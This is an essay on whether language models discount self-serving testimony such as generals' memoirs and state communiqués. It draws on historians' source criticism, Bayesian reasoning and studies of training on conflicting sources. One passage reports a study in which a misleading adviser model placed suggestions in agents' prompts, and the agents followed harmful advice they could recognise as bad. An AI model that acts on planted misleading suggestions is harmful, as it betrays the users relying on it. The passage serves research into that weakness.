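# Do language models apply source criticism to self-serving testimony in their training data?

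## How historians weigh interested testimony, and what it would mean for a model to do so

Source criticism is the historian's practice of judging a document by who made it, when, what they knew and what they stood to gain, before relying on its contents. An interested source is a person or body that gains if readers believe its account, such as a general who writes memoirs, a ministry that issues communiqués or a company that pays for favourable articles. Historians discount the claims of interested sources, which means that they change their beliefs less in response to a claim because the source stands to gain from it.

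Self-serving testimony makes up a good part of the text that language models learn from. A language model is a program that produces text after training on an enormous collection of existing text. That collection includes victors' histories, press releases and state-coordinated media (news text that a government has scripted or selected), along with court records and scholarship. People ask these programs about wars, governments and companies every day. Whether the answers discount self-serving testimony in anything like the way historians do is an open question, and testing it requires first defining precisely what historians do.

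### The rules of source criticism

Historians usually trace modern source criticism to Leopold von Ranke, who in 1824 published his first book, on early modern Europe, with a separate volume criticising its sources. The method became especially well established in the Nordic countries. *Changing the Subject* (Edelberg and Simonsen, 2015) observes that historians there routinely invoke it as the necessary foundation of their profession. Swedish textbooks commonly teach four criteria: authenticity (whether the document is what it purports to be), closeness to the events in time and place, dependence on other sources, and tendency (the Scandinavian term for a source's slant).

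Langlois and Seignobos's *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898) sets out detailed working rules. It starts from distrust, because a source's author may have lied or been mistaken. Style is no guide, since a practised liar can sound sincere and supply plenty of detail. The historian therefore works through two lists of questions, one on the author's good faith and one on the author's accuracy.

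Langlois and Seignobos began their list on good faith with interest, asking whether the author wanted some practical advantage from the reader. They thought most official documents were written with such an aim. They cautioned that the historian has to ask what the author took his interest to be, which may not be what a modern reader would want in his place. They added that the interest may be collective, because an author belongs at once to a family, a party, a country and a church, and may bend the truth for whichever of them he cares about most.

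To judge accuracy, historians mainly ask when the author wrote. They trust notes made on the spot more than accounts written years later from memory, because memories can be confused with one another. For this reason Langlois and Seignobos especially distrust memoirs and would treat them as second-hand documents, even though they look like eyewitness testimony. Even a general describing his own battle mostly repeats what his officers told him.

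Historians also check whether sources that agree are independent. Documents that agree can look like separate observations, but if a hundred authors reproduce one statement, "these hundred copies would amount to no more than one observation". Agreement counts as corroboration only if the sources did not copy one another or a common original. Langlois and Seignobos add that witnesses who never read each other's work may still share an interest or a vanity, which also makes their agreement inconclusive. Where only one account survives, they would have the historian attribute it to its author ("Thucydides states") rather than assert it as fact.

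By the same logic, historians give extra weight to a statement against interest, a claim that harms the person who makes it, because the author would have had little reason to write it unless it was true. Langlois and Seignobos accept the argument but list ways in which historians have abused it. They read Charles IX of France's declaration that he was responsible for the St Bartholomew's Day massacre as a false boast, though it sounds like a confession. A Protestant who accuses other Protestants may belong to a rival sect. The rule works only where the historian knows what effect the author wanted and which group the author was writing for.

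Historians should criticise each statement in a document separately, rather than accept or reject the document as a whole. Langlois and Seignobos complain of colleagues who sort authors into trustworthy and untrustworthy and then believe everything in Thucydides. Bagge (2016), in *Weibullskolen*, describes the opposite mistake, made by the brothers Lauritz and Curt Weibull, who founded the strict Swedish school of source criticism. In 1520 Christian II of Denmark had his Swedish opponents executed in Stockholm. Three churchmen had put their seals to the accusation against the victims, and in a 1523 report they pleaded that they had not known it would lead to executions. The report also described a sentence passed by the king. The Weibulls dismissed the whole report as an excuse. Bagge agrees that the plea of ignorance is hard to believe, but sees no reason to think that the churchmen invented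 the king's sentence, since his part in the trial must have been common knowledge and a lie about it would have damaged the rest of their defence. How much to discount a statement therefore depends on both the claim and the source, and the discount can be large for one statement in a report and close to zero for the next.

### Keeping the biased source

Historians seldom discard an interested source altogether, but they use it to answer a different question. In *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien*, written during the Second World War, Bloch divides evidence into testimony that its makers intended for readers and the traces left by "witnesses in spite of themselves". The first kind includes Herodotus and the memoirs of Marshal Joffre, and the second includes a Lucca merchant's business letters and the kitchen refuse of a lake village. Bloch concedes that business letters can also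 contain lies, but nobody devised those lies to mislead later generations.

More interestingly, Bloch points out that a historian can read intended testimony for its unintended content. The Duke of Saint-Simon's memoirs of the court of Louis XIV are often wrong about events but are very good evidence of how a great nobleman thought. Most early medieval saints' lives are useless as evidence about the saints but invaluable for studying the habits of the period in which they were written. Ginzburg (2016), in *Unintentional Revelations*, quotes Bloch's name for this way of reading, "a victory of intelligence over mere facts". English-speaking students often learn the distinction in the historian Arthur Marwick's terms, witting and unwitting testimony. As the extract in *Marwick on Witting and Unwitting Testimony* makes clear, the adjectives describe the author's awareness, so one document can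 contain both kinds.

The German scholar Ernst Bernheim applied the idea to medieval chronicles. By Bagge's account, Bernheim held that medieval churchmen wrote history to a pattern taken from Augustine, which contrasted just kings with tyrants. The pattern makes their chronicles poor evidence of what kings did but good evidence of what churchmen valued. Bagge considers this picture of the Middle Ages largely out of date, but historians still judge a slanted source separately as evidence of events and as evidence of its writer's values.

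Present-day Nordic teaching assumes that every source is slanted. OsloMet's *Theoretical Foundations of Digital Source Criticism*, part of a handbook for journalists, has as its first principle that every source has a tendency, and it recommends paying as much attention to what a source omits as to what it includes. According to OsloMet's *Tendency*, the useful question is which tendency a source has. As a practical remedy, Scandinavian history textbooks recommend setting a source beside one with the opposite tendency.

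### The generals' memoirs

The Wehrmacht was the regular armed forces of Nazi Germany, separate from the SS, the Nazi party's own armed organisation. After 1945, former officers and sympathetic West German authors spread the story that the Wehrmacht had fought an honourable war while the SS committed the crimes, now known as the myth of the "clean Wehrmacht". Much of it appeared in memoirs, including those of the tank general Heinz Guderian, published in 1951, and Field Marshal Erich von Manstein, whose *Verlorene Siege* came out in 1955 and in English as *Lost Victories* in 1958. Manstein claimed that Germany's professional soldiers could have beaten the Soviet Union if Hitler had not kept interfering.

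Manstein had strong reasons to want readers to believe this. A British court in Hamburg had tried him in 1949 on seventeen charges of war crimes, convicted him on nine and sentenced him to eighteen years, of which he served four. Former officers also had a collective interest in the claim, since West Germany was founding a new army in 1955 and they hoped to serve in it with their reputations intact. The book was also a recollection, written a decade or more after the events.

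The agreement among the generals' memoirs was weak corroboration, because the generals shared an interest and some of them had worked on the story together. Manstein and Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff until September 1942, were among five senior officers who wrote a joint memorandum in the army's defence for the Nuremberg tribunal in November 1945. Halder later oversaw a programme for the US Army in which some 700 former German officers wrote more than 2,500 studies of the war. Much of the testimony that English-language readers took to be independent came from this one circle.

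Historians disproved the myth largely by using records the army had produced for its own use. Halder kept a shorthand diary during the war, and its entry for 30 March 1941 records Hitler telling the assembled commanders that the coming campaign in the east would be a war of extermination. This private record, made at the time, refutes the claim that the army's leaders did not know what sort of war they were planning. An order signed by Manstein and dated 20 November 1941 called for the eradication of the "Jewish-Bolshevik system". Historians have compared such records with the memoirs in works including Omer Bartov's 1985 study of German divisions on the Eastern Front and Wolfram Wette's 2002 book on the Wehrmacht.

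Historians still use the memoirs. Manstein had little reason to falsify the position of a corps on a given day, so historians may use his book for that kind of detail after checking it. The book is also excellent evidence of how the officer corps wanted to be remembered.

Defeated German generals wrote a good deal of the history of their war against the Soviet Union, and for years many readers in the victorious Western countries accepted their version. The Cold War helped, because the Soviet Union was now NATO's enemy and its archives were closed. A reader who took the saying that victors write history as a reason to distrust only the winners would have had no reason to doubt Manstein's account.

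### The arithmetic of an interested witness

Probability theory gives the discount an exact form. Express belief in a claim as odds, so that a probability of 50% is odds of 1 and a probability of 80% is odds of 4. Bayes' rule then states how testimony should change the odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance that the witness affirms the claim if it is true ÷ chance that the witness affirms it if it is false)

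Suppose a neutral witness affirms a true claim 95% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. This witness's testimony multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 9.5. An interested witness also affirms the true claim 95% of the time, but affirms the false one 80% of the time because it is flattering. That testimony multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. The table shows the results for a reader who begins at 50%, along with some further cases. All the rates are invented for illustration.

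| Testimony | If true | If false | Odds multiplied by | Belief, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral witness affirms the claim | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 90% |
| Interested witness affirms a flattering claim | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% |
| Interested witness does not make the flattering claim | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Interested witness admits a damaging claim | 30% | 1% | 30 | 97% |
| Ten reprints of one press release, counted once | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% |
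| The same ten reprints, counted as ten witnesses | – | – | 5.6 | 85% |

The interested witness in this example affirms true claims at least as reliably as the neutral one. His testimony counts for less only because he would probably make the same claim if it were false, so making it tells the listener almost nothing. His silence is far more informative, which explains the Nordic advice about omissions. An interested party rarely makes an admission against interest, but it can outweigh a neutral witness's testimony because he would almost never invent it. If Charles IX was proud of the massacre, the 1% chance of a false admission is much too low, and most of the effect disappears.

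Reprints add nothing because a newspaper that prints every release it receives is as likely to print a false one as a true one. Each reprint after the first therefore multiplies the odds by exactly 1. A reader who forgets this and multiplies by 1.2 ten times over ends up nearly as convinced as if a neutral witness had spoken. A hundred reprints counted in this way would produce odds of about 29 million to one. (An editor who checks releases and drops the false ones is another matter. That editor's decision to print is evidence, and the multiplier rises above 1.)

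The rates are the weak point of the calculation, because nobody has counted how often field marshals make false claims that flatter them. Historians estimate the rates informally, claim by claim, from what they know of the author's situation. Psychologists have derived them from the speaker's incentives, using formal models of a motivated speaker.

People without historical training do something similar in everyday life. Sperber and colleagues, in a 2010 paper, called it epistemic vigilance, which Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, defines after them as the evaluation of communicated information from a source. Listeners judge the content against what they already know, and they judge the source's competence and honesty. Adjusting trust to a speaker's intentions and incentives is called motivational vigilance. This seems to conflict with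 the view of Langlois and Seignobos, who thought that the natural impulse was to believe everything. Kubsch's account is compatible with both views, because it holds that listeners quickly check every message but may fail to act on the result, particularly when the message is fluent and confident.

### Where a model could apply the discount

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model. Developers gather a corpus of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from web pages, books and other text. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After this process has been repeated across the whole corpus, the model can continue almost any text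 and, as a by-product, answer many factual questions. Fine-tuning, which is later training on smaller, chosen sets of examples, turns the model into an assistant.

During training on *Lost Victories*, a model scores better by predicting what Manstein wrote, whether or not he was right, because the scoring does not distinguish true sentences from false ones. Training leaves the model with a very large number of small changes to its weights, mixed with the changes from every other document, rather than a copy of the book.

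A model might therefore show source criticism in two situations. In the first, a user asks about the German army in Russia without supplying a document, and the model answers from what it learned in training. For the model to discount the memoirs here, either training must have given them less influence on what it treats as true, or it must have stored the rival accounts together with something about their authors, so that it can weigh them when it answers. In the second, the user pastes a chapter of Manstein into the prompt. The author, date and purpose may then be visible, and a model that has learned the rules of source criticism from textbooks could apply them.

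A model that judges testimony well in a prompt may not have done so when learning from its training data. Prompt experiments are far easier to run, and they make up much of the research on vigilance in models. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on web navigation, online shopping and code review while an adviser, itself a language model, placed suggestions in the prompt. When the adviser had instructions to mislead, the models' success rate fell by about 40 percentage points on average. When the researchers asked the same models to put a value on the suggested action, the models on average rated harmful suggestions below zero and helpful ones above it, so they often followed bad advice even though they could tell it from good. A model's ability to recite the rule about memoirs, or even to apply it on request, is therefore poor evidence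 that the rule affects its ordinary answers.

### Four signs, and a confound

The historians' rules translate into four things that an experimenter could look for in a model.

1. Self-serving claims count for less. The same claim raises the model's confidence less when it comes from a party that benefits from it than when it comes from a party with nothing to gain.
2. Statements against interest count for more. An army's admission of a massacre moves the model further than the same army's denial.
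3. Copies count once. Ten reprints of a press release have no more effect than one, while a second, independent report does have an effect.
4. The answer says whose account it is. Where the evidence comes down to one interested party, the model writes "according to Manstein" and does not state the claim as fact.

The fourth sign is weak evidence when it appears alone, because a model can learn to attribute claims as a matter of style without relying on them any less. Researchers need to check all four signs on sources from opposing camps. Bagge argues that the Weibulls, though rigorous, used source criticism largely to attack the national and conservative ideas they disliked. A model that discounted one government's claims and accepted its rival's would have a political slant, and a test that used only the first government's claims would not reveal it.

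The main difficulty in interpreting any such test is that a model that disputes a memoir may only be repeating historians who disputed it. A current model asked whether the Wehrmacht stayed out of Nazi crimes will very probably answer no, and may add that the generals' memoirs are apologetic. That answer is correct, but a model with no capacity for source criticism would also produce it by repeating the prevailing view in its corpus, which Bartov, Wette and decades of later writing have shaped.

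A model trained only on English-language books printed before 1960 would have seen a great deal of Guderian's and Manstein's own writing, along with admiring introductions by British military writers, and little that disputed their accounts. It would repeat the generals' version if it simply followed the balance of its corpus. If it practised source criticism, it would still hedge, because it could take into account the two men's rank, Manstein's war crimes conviction and the date of composition. Today's models are in the same position with any source that critics have not yet addressed, such as last month's press release, accounts of a war still in progress or a minor official's unreviewed memoirs.

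Researchers can avoid the confound by choosing material that has no critics, or by holding a claim fixed and changing only who makes it. The cleanest method is to invent the war, the general and the memoir, then train a model on them. This guarantees that the model has no historian to copy, but the researchers must write every document themselves or generate it using a language model, and the results may lack the interconnected memoirs, rebuttals and reprints that follow a real war.

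## What next-word training does with conflicting accounts

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text accurately, whether or not the text is true. When a ministry's document contradicts a witness's, the model scores best by predicting each source's claim in that source's own document. Its later answer to a user about the disputed event depends largely on which source the question resembles.

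### The corpus as a mixture of sources

Assume that every document in a corpus comes from some source s, such as a ministry, a newspaper or a historian. The probability of a piece of text is then

p(text) = sum over s of p(s) × p(text | s)

Here p(s) is the share of the corpus that source s wrote, and p(text | s) is the chance that s would write this particular text. Most documents carry no reliable label, so the model has to infer the source from the words so far:

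p(next words | opening) = sum over s of p(s | opening) × p(next words | opening, s)

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested a small version of this situation. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles from an imaginary encyclopedia, each containing ten propositions and written by a single unnamed author. Some authors believed one set of propositions, some believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. The network learned to distinguish these three types of author. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. Andreas could also set that state by hand to make the network write mostly as one type of author.

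Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect such a model as a whole to hold a belief about any disputed claim, and that the beliefs belong to the authors it can imitate. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a model believes the generals or the ministry, but one can ask whose account it gives in answer to a particular question.

### Eighty reprints against twenty witnesses

In an invented country, a demonstration on a bridge ends in gunfire. A model's training corpus contains only 100 documents about the shooting. Eighty repeat the interior ministry's announcement that the demonstrators shot first. The other 20, by witnesses who had no contact with one another, report that the soldiers shot first.

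Training measures error in bits. If a model gave probability p to the words that came next, its error is log2(1/p), so confident mistakes produce large errors. If nothing in a document reveals its source before the sentence about who shot first, the best possible model gives the ministry's version a probability of 80%, and its error averages 0.72 bits per document. A model that followed a historian's verdict and gave the witnesses' version 95% would average 3.47 bits, almost five times as much. If a letterhead reveals the source, the error can fall close to zero, but only for a model that confidently predicts the ministry's claim under the ministry's letterhead.

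A user's question may also hint at the source. In the table below, the ministry's texts use "rioters" nine times in ten and "protesters" otherwise, while the witnesses' texts do the reverse.

| Question or method | Ministry's version | Witnesses' version |
|---|---|---|
| Question with no hint of a source | 80% | 20% |
| Question about the "rioters" | 97% | 3% |
| Question about the "protesters" | 31% | 69% |
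| Counting the 80 reprints as one source | 5% | 95% |

The first three rows follow from the mixture formula. The last row shows what a reader would get by counting independent sources, before giving the ministry's account less weight because of its interest. Developers usually remove identical and nearly identical documents before training, which would remove some of the reprints but not versions an editor had reworded.

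Running a model at a low temperature, as many applications do, can widen the gap because this setting favours the most likely continuation. At a temperature of 0.5, the ministry's 80% becomes 94%, and at zero the model always gives the ministry's version.

Real corpora may be more lopsided than this one. Some accounts survive mainly in speech, in badly digitised archives or in languages with little text online, and censors remove others. A model trained on such a corpus will tend to favour the prominent account of a historical event over a rarer one, even when the rarer one is correct.

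### Why discounting might emerge anyway

The example assumes that the model learns only how often the sources write and what words they use. It might learn more, because estimating an author's reliability helps to predict what the author will write next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) analyses an artificial corpus of paired statements in which either both statements are correct or both have random answers. An error in the first statement therefore means that the answer in the second will be random. With very many possible answers, using the first statement's accuracy to predict the second answer reduces prediction loss by up to one bit per pair, and the reduction is largest when half the pairs are correct.

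The one-layer model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. After about 7,500 batches, it had also developed an internal signal that separated correct pairs from false ones. Llama 3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model, showed the behaviour the theory predicts. When a prompt began with two false sentences, the correct completion of the next sentence was about 4.6 times less probable than when it began with two true ones.

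In this analysis, however, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often for its subject in training. In the bridge corpus, that would be the ministry's answer. The same mechanism could therefore lead the model to treat the witnesses' texts as unreliable and predict further errors in them. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real documents is also weak. Ravfogel and colleagues found that "false" events occurred together in news articles about twice as often as chance would predict, but their labels mark events that an article reports as not having happened, so a strike accurately reported as cancelled would count as "false".

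Another argument is that honest authors tend to agree because they describe the same events, while mistakes can vary. *Transcendence* (Zhang et al., 2024) proves a simple case in which a source sometimes answers at random and otherwise answers correctly. A model that imitates this source will outperform it at a low enough temperature, because the correct answer is the most common one. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested this with 100 simulated authors, each of whom got only about 20% of the facts about a fictional world right. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

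Those authors made their mistakes independently. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, in which case a majority vote fails. A model can still outperform its sources if each source writes mostly about what it knows. For two sources a and b, they show that this requires the following product to be positive on average across questions:

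(accuracy of a − accuracy of b) × (a's share of the text − b's share of the text)

This condition holds for lawyers, who write more about law than other people do and are more often right about it, but not for interested sources, which often write most about the subjects on which they have most to hide. If the ministry is right 10% of the time about shootings by soldiers, the witnesses are right 90% of the time, and the ministry supplies 80% of the text, the difference in accuracy multiplied by the difference in share of text is (0.1 − 0.9) × (0.8 − 0.2), or −0.48.

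Probably the best argument that next-word training can produce source criticism is that the training data contains examples of it. To predict how a historian will discuss a newly published memoir, a model has to predict the historian's judgment of it, including how much the historian will discount the author's self-serving claims. A model could learn to do this well and apply it to memoirs that no historian has reviewed. But it would also learn to imitate many other kinds of writers. It would answer a plain question as a historian would only if the question resembled the opening of a historian's text, or if later fine-tuning had taught it to answer that way.

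### The persona hypothesis

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives an influential account of how a model might do this for truth in general. Sources that tend to be right, such as public health agencies and good newspapers, share features of style and belief. A model could group them into a truthful persona and use it to predict what these sources would say on subjects it has not seen them write about.

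Their first tests used Alpaca, an early assistant model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A classifier given only Alpaca's internal state as it processed a question could predict somewhat better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. The researchers then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% when scored by a model, and from 32% to 58% when scored by humans. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the model-scored share to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement.

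A fairly small set of examples therefore changed Alpaca's answers on many subjects, which is easier to explain if the model already had something like a truthful voice to switch to. Joshi and colleagues mention a more mundane explanation for part of the gain. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so a model can improve by learning to say no. On a separate collection of misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

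The second set of experiments tested where a persona could come from. The researchers trained small models on equations, each labelled with the invented agent who had written it. Every operator had two possible meanings, and the researchers picked one at random as the true one. In one corpus, some agents almost always used the true meaning and others almost never did. In the other, each agent was right about a different set of operators. The researchers then tested the models on an operator that certain agents had never used in training.

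In the first corpus, the model expected an agent with a truthful record to use the new operator's true meaning and an agent with an untruthful record to use the false one. In the second corpus, it showed no clear pattern and even expected the most truthful agent to be wrong. Further probing indicated that the model computed both the true and the false answer before choosing one. A model's weights can evidently hold conflicting accounts at once, as they would need to for the model to discount testimony when it answers.

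The experiment reveals little about source criticism because the researchers chose the true meanings at random. Only the pattern of agreement among agents distinguished truth from falsehood in the data, and the model learned to recognise two camps. State newspapers also share a style and a set of claims, and a model could form a persona from them just as easily. Fine-tuning might later select the more reliable camp, but the people who wrote the fine-tuning examples would then have done the source criticism.

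A persona is also too coarse, because it assigns an author one reputation across all subjects, a habit that Langlois and Seignobos criticised in other historians. A ministry may be accurate about rainfall and unreliable about its own soldiers. To judge its statements properly, a model would have to learn which subjects the ministry has a stake in.

### One author, one vote

A model that does not favour a reliable group of authors may simply average the views of all its authors. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, tested this with simulated authors whose beliefs they knew exactly. They created 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent opinion about how to rank items from a set of 200 and wrote only what they believed. The researchers suggest picturing the items as tennis players ordered by height. The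 authors in each society contributed equally to a corpus of 101,000 short texts in an artificial language, and the researchers trained a new model on each corpus. They then hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" in a sentence and measured the probability the model gave to each word.

The models' confidence in a statement roughly matched the share of authors in favour of it. The two typically differed by 10 to 15 percentage points when more than two thirds of the authors had expressed a view. The match was much worse for statements that few or no authors had discussed.

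Averaging of this kind can produce a story that no author told. Suppose three authors rank Anna, Bea and Carla from tallest to shortest. The first ranks them Anna, Bea, Carla, the second Bea, Carla, Anna, and the third Carla, Anna, Bea. A majority then holds that Anna is taller than Bea, that Bea is taller than Carla, and that Carla is taller than Anna. These three claims can't all be true, even though each author's ranking is consistent. Some of the trained models violated as many as one in five of the logical constraints that Betz and Richardson checked, and violations were more common in models trained on authors whose majority views contained them. A model that learned about the bridge in this way might combine the ministry's timeline with the witnesses' casualty count and give an account that matches neither side's.

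Betz and Richardson reduced the contradictions by having each model write out consequences of its own beliefs and then train on the results. This makes the beliefs more consistent but adds no information about which authors were right, so the model could just as easily end up with beliefs that are consistent but false.

The paper summarises its finding as "one author, one vote", but every author wrote the same amount, so the experiment cannot show whether a ministry with 80 documents would receive one vote or 80. Confidence matched votes more closely in societies whose authors repeated fewer statements more often, which suggests that repetition matters. The simulated world also had no true ranking, and no author gained anything from a reader's agreement.

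### Random errors and coherent false rules

In the bridge example, one repeated falsehood conflicts with an account that witnesses agree on, while Abreu and colleagues' simulated authors each made different mistakes. *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* (Krestnikov, 2026) directly compared these two kinds of falsehood by training models on worked solutions to math problems, half of them correct. In one version of the corpus, each wrong solution contained its own random error. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, for example that a(b + c) equals ab + c.

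In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov put the correct solution beside one wrong solution and counted how often a model assigned the correct one a higher probability. When correct and wrong solutions were equally frequent, models strongly favored the correct solution over random errors, but showed no preference when the errors followed a coherent rule. The proposed explanation was compression. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to encoding it briefly, and one set of correct rules takes less space than a long list of unrelated errors. A coherent false rule is about as short as the correct one, so it has no disadvantage. The theory also predicted that a more complicated false system would do worse, and this appeared to be the case. The correct solution won 46.6% of comparisons when there was one false rule and 88.3% when ten false rules competed.

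In the current version, *Truth as a Compression Artifact*, Krestnikov withdraws that evidence because the pairwise test was misleading. If a model gives 40% of its probability to the correct answer and 6% to each of ten wrong ones, the correct answer is far more probable than any single wrong answer, but the wrong answers total 60%. Adding false rules spreads the probability of error over more wrong answers, so the correct answer wins more comparisons without becoming more probable.

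Krestnikov therefore added up the probability of every wrong answer the error generator could produce. By that measure, the correct answer's share fell from 47.9% with one false rule to 38.7% with ten, the opposite of what the theory predicted. A separate experiment made the false rule steadily longer. As the rule grew, in models with 86 million weights, the correct answer's share rose from 56% to 72% against the one wrong answer in the corpus, but fell from 56% to 51% against all possible wrong answers.

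A smaller effect remained against random errors. At 86 million parameters, the model gave the correct answer 59.0% of the probability, compared with 77.6% in the pairwise test. A model that only matched the frequencies in its corpus would give it 50%. Against the main coherent false rules, the correct answer's share was 43.5% to 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the slightly shorter wording of the false solutions. Against one false rule that was constructed differently, the correct answer's share was 55.6%, for reasons still unknown.

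The work also covers models from 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters. On one of the two main corpora, models below 86 million parameters showed no preference for the correct answer even against random errors, partly because the smallest had not properly learned the mathematics. For the larger models, Krestnikov added a condition in which one visible digit in the problem determined which wrong answer the corpus gave, so a model could learn to predict the error. The table gives the correct answer's share.

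| Wrong answers in the corpus | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| One coherent false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| Errors that a visible digit determines | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.2% | 99.0% |

The modest preference for the truth did not grow with size, and it disappeared when the model could predict the errors. The below-half figures for predictable errors are hard to interpret, because the correct answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer in the corpus. Krestnikov could not tell whether these models had moved towards the false system or had only become less sure of the correct one.

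### From false arithmetic to an official story

A coordinated official story resembles the coherent false rule in some important ways. Its repetitions agree with one another, and anyone who knows the official line can guess the next statement. Krestnikov found a similar result in ordinary prose after replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs with consistent false substitutes. The models chose the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. Frequency then had a strong effect. When 80% of the mathematical solutions followed a coherent false rule and 20% were correct, as in the bridge example, the smallest models preferred the false solution in 90% of comparisons. (The pairwise test is sound here, because there is only one wrong answer to each problem.)

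Self-interest may even give a false account an advantage in training. If a ministry blames the demonstrators after every shooting, a historian treats that pattern as a reason to trust the ministry's accounts less, but in pretraining it mainly makes the ministry's texts easier for the model to predict.

The comparison with mathematics fails in several ways, some of which make the truth harder to learn and some easier. A model can work out the correct solution to an equation from the equation itself, which gives correct answers an advantage over random slips. Nobody can deduce who shot first on a bridge, so the model has to memorise the witnesses' account just as it memorises the ministry's, and for a single event neither account is much shorter than the other. In this respect, the truth seems harder to learn from testimony than from arithmetic.

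However, a false account of a shooting may conflict with hospital admissions, ammunition records and the ministry's own earlier statements, whereas most of Krestnikov's false rules did not have to agree with anything else. When Krestnikov added steps that checked a false result against other mathematics, the smallest models chose the correct solution in 71% of comparisons, up from 47%, and models with 86 million parameters did so in 60%. These are pairwise results without the later correction, so they may overstate the effect. They suggest that a model could be less likely to favor a lie if its training data contains evidence against it, though a government that controls the newspapers may also control the hospital records.

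The mathematical corpora also don't attribute solutions to authors, such as a general or a ministry, so the models had no source to discount. The results show only what happens when content and frequency are the only evidence available. Real documents usually give some indication of who wrote them. Models can learn to trust one labelled source over another if training makes the labels informative, but an experimenter has to supply the labels and make some sources reliable.

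## Fine-tuning experiments with reliable and unreliable sources

A label is evidence of a source's reliability if the claims under it consistently agree or disagree with the rest of the training data. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) built a small training set with such labels to test whether a model trained on it would then learn more from the source with the better record. It did, although the difference was modest.

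### Two tags and four thousand famous people

The researchers used Pythia 2.8B, an openly available pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters, and basic facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with aliases, meaningless strings such as "xyz", and wrote two kinds of training text. Definitions linked an alias to a name. Question-and-answer pairs gave a fact about the person, such as occupation or nationality, using only the alias. Each definition carried one of two tags representing two sources. The tags were random six-character strings, so the model could not have learned during pretraining whether either source was reliable.

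In the first stage of fine-tuning, each tag marked the definitions of 1,000 people. The definitions under tag A always agreed with the question-and-answer pairs, and those under tag B never did. The second stage used definitions of new aliases, 320 for each tag, and no question-and-answer pairs, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was reliable.

| Stage and tag | Definition | Facts in the question-and-answer pairs |
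|---|---|---|
| One, tag A | xyz is Cleopatra | xyz was a queen |
| One, tag B | abc is Socrates | abc lived in the UK |
| Two, tag A | bgn is Darwin | none |
| Two, tag B | qwe is Curie | none |

The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases and scored its answers as though every new definition were correct. The model scored higher on aliases introduced with tag A. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as "small but significant". They averaged the results over 20 runs, each with new aliases, tags and groupings. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, overall accuracy was lower but the gap between the tags was wider.

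They call the effect implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because it came from ordinary next-word training, not from an algorithm designed to produce it. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. It also learned to predict the wording of both tags' definitions equally well, with practically the same training error. The difference appeared only when the model had to use a definition to answer a question. This discount is in the weights, where a model would need it to answer questions about the German army without a document in the prompt.

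The model did not fully discount the false definitions. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on people whose definitions were false and marked with tag B than on people with no definition.

Among Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. The researchers expected this, because a model can detect an error in a statement with tag B only if it has already learned, for instance, that Socrates did not live in the UK. They also found the effect in Llama 2 7B, in the larger GPT-Neo models and with a second dataset about films and books. Results for T5-3B, which has a different design, were harder to interpret. A weak version of the effect appeared even in a small network that they trained from scratch on lists of numbers.

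The effect also depended on word order. It was clear when the person's name came last in the definition, as in "tag, xyz, Cleopatra", and mostly disappeared in other orders. Models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", so a model trained on "Cleopatra, xyz" may be unable to recall Cleopatra when given xyz. A preference for reliable sources that depends on word order could easily fail in ordinary prose, where a byline may appear above the article, within it, or not at all.

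### How the preference might arise

Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no conclusive explanation, but they tested two. One concerns gradients. Each training example pushes the model's weights in some direction, which its gradient describes. If a definition and a correct answer about the same person push in similar directions, learning the definition also teaches the answer. The researchers measured this as

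alignment = average of cos(gradient of a definition, gradient of a question about the same alias)

The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers calculated it for the second-stage aliases before the model had trained on any of them, and it was higher for definitions with tag A. After the first stage, a step of training on tag A's new claims would therefore change the model's answers more.

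It is less certain why training should lead to such a state. Earlier theoretical work suggests that training on small batches of examples favours weights at which gradients align. The preference for tag A weakened as the researchers increased the batch size, and practically disappeared when each step used almost the whole dataset. But accuracy also fell on every kind of question, so the test is inconclusive.

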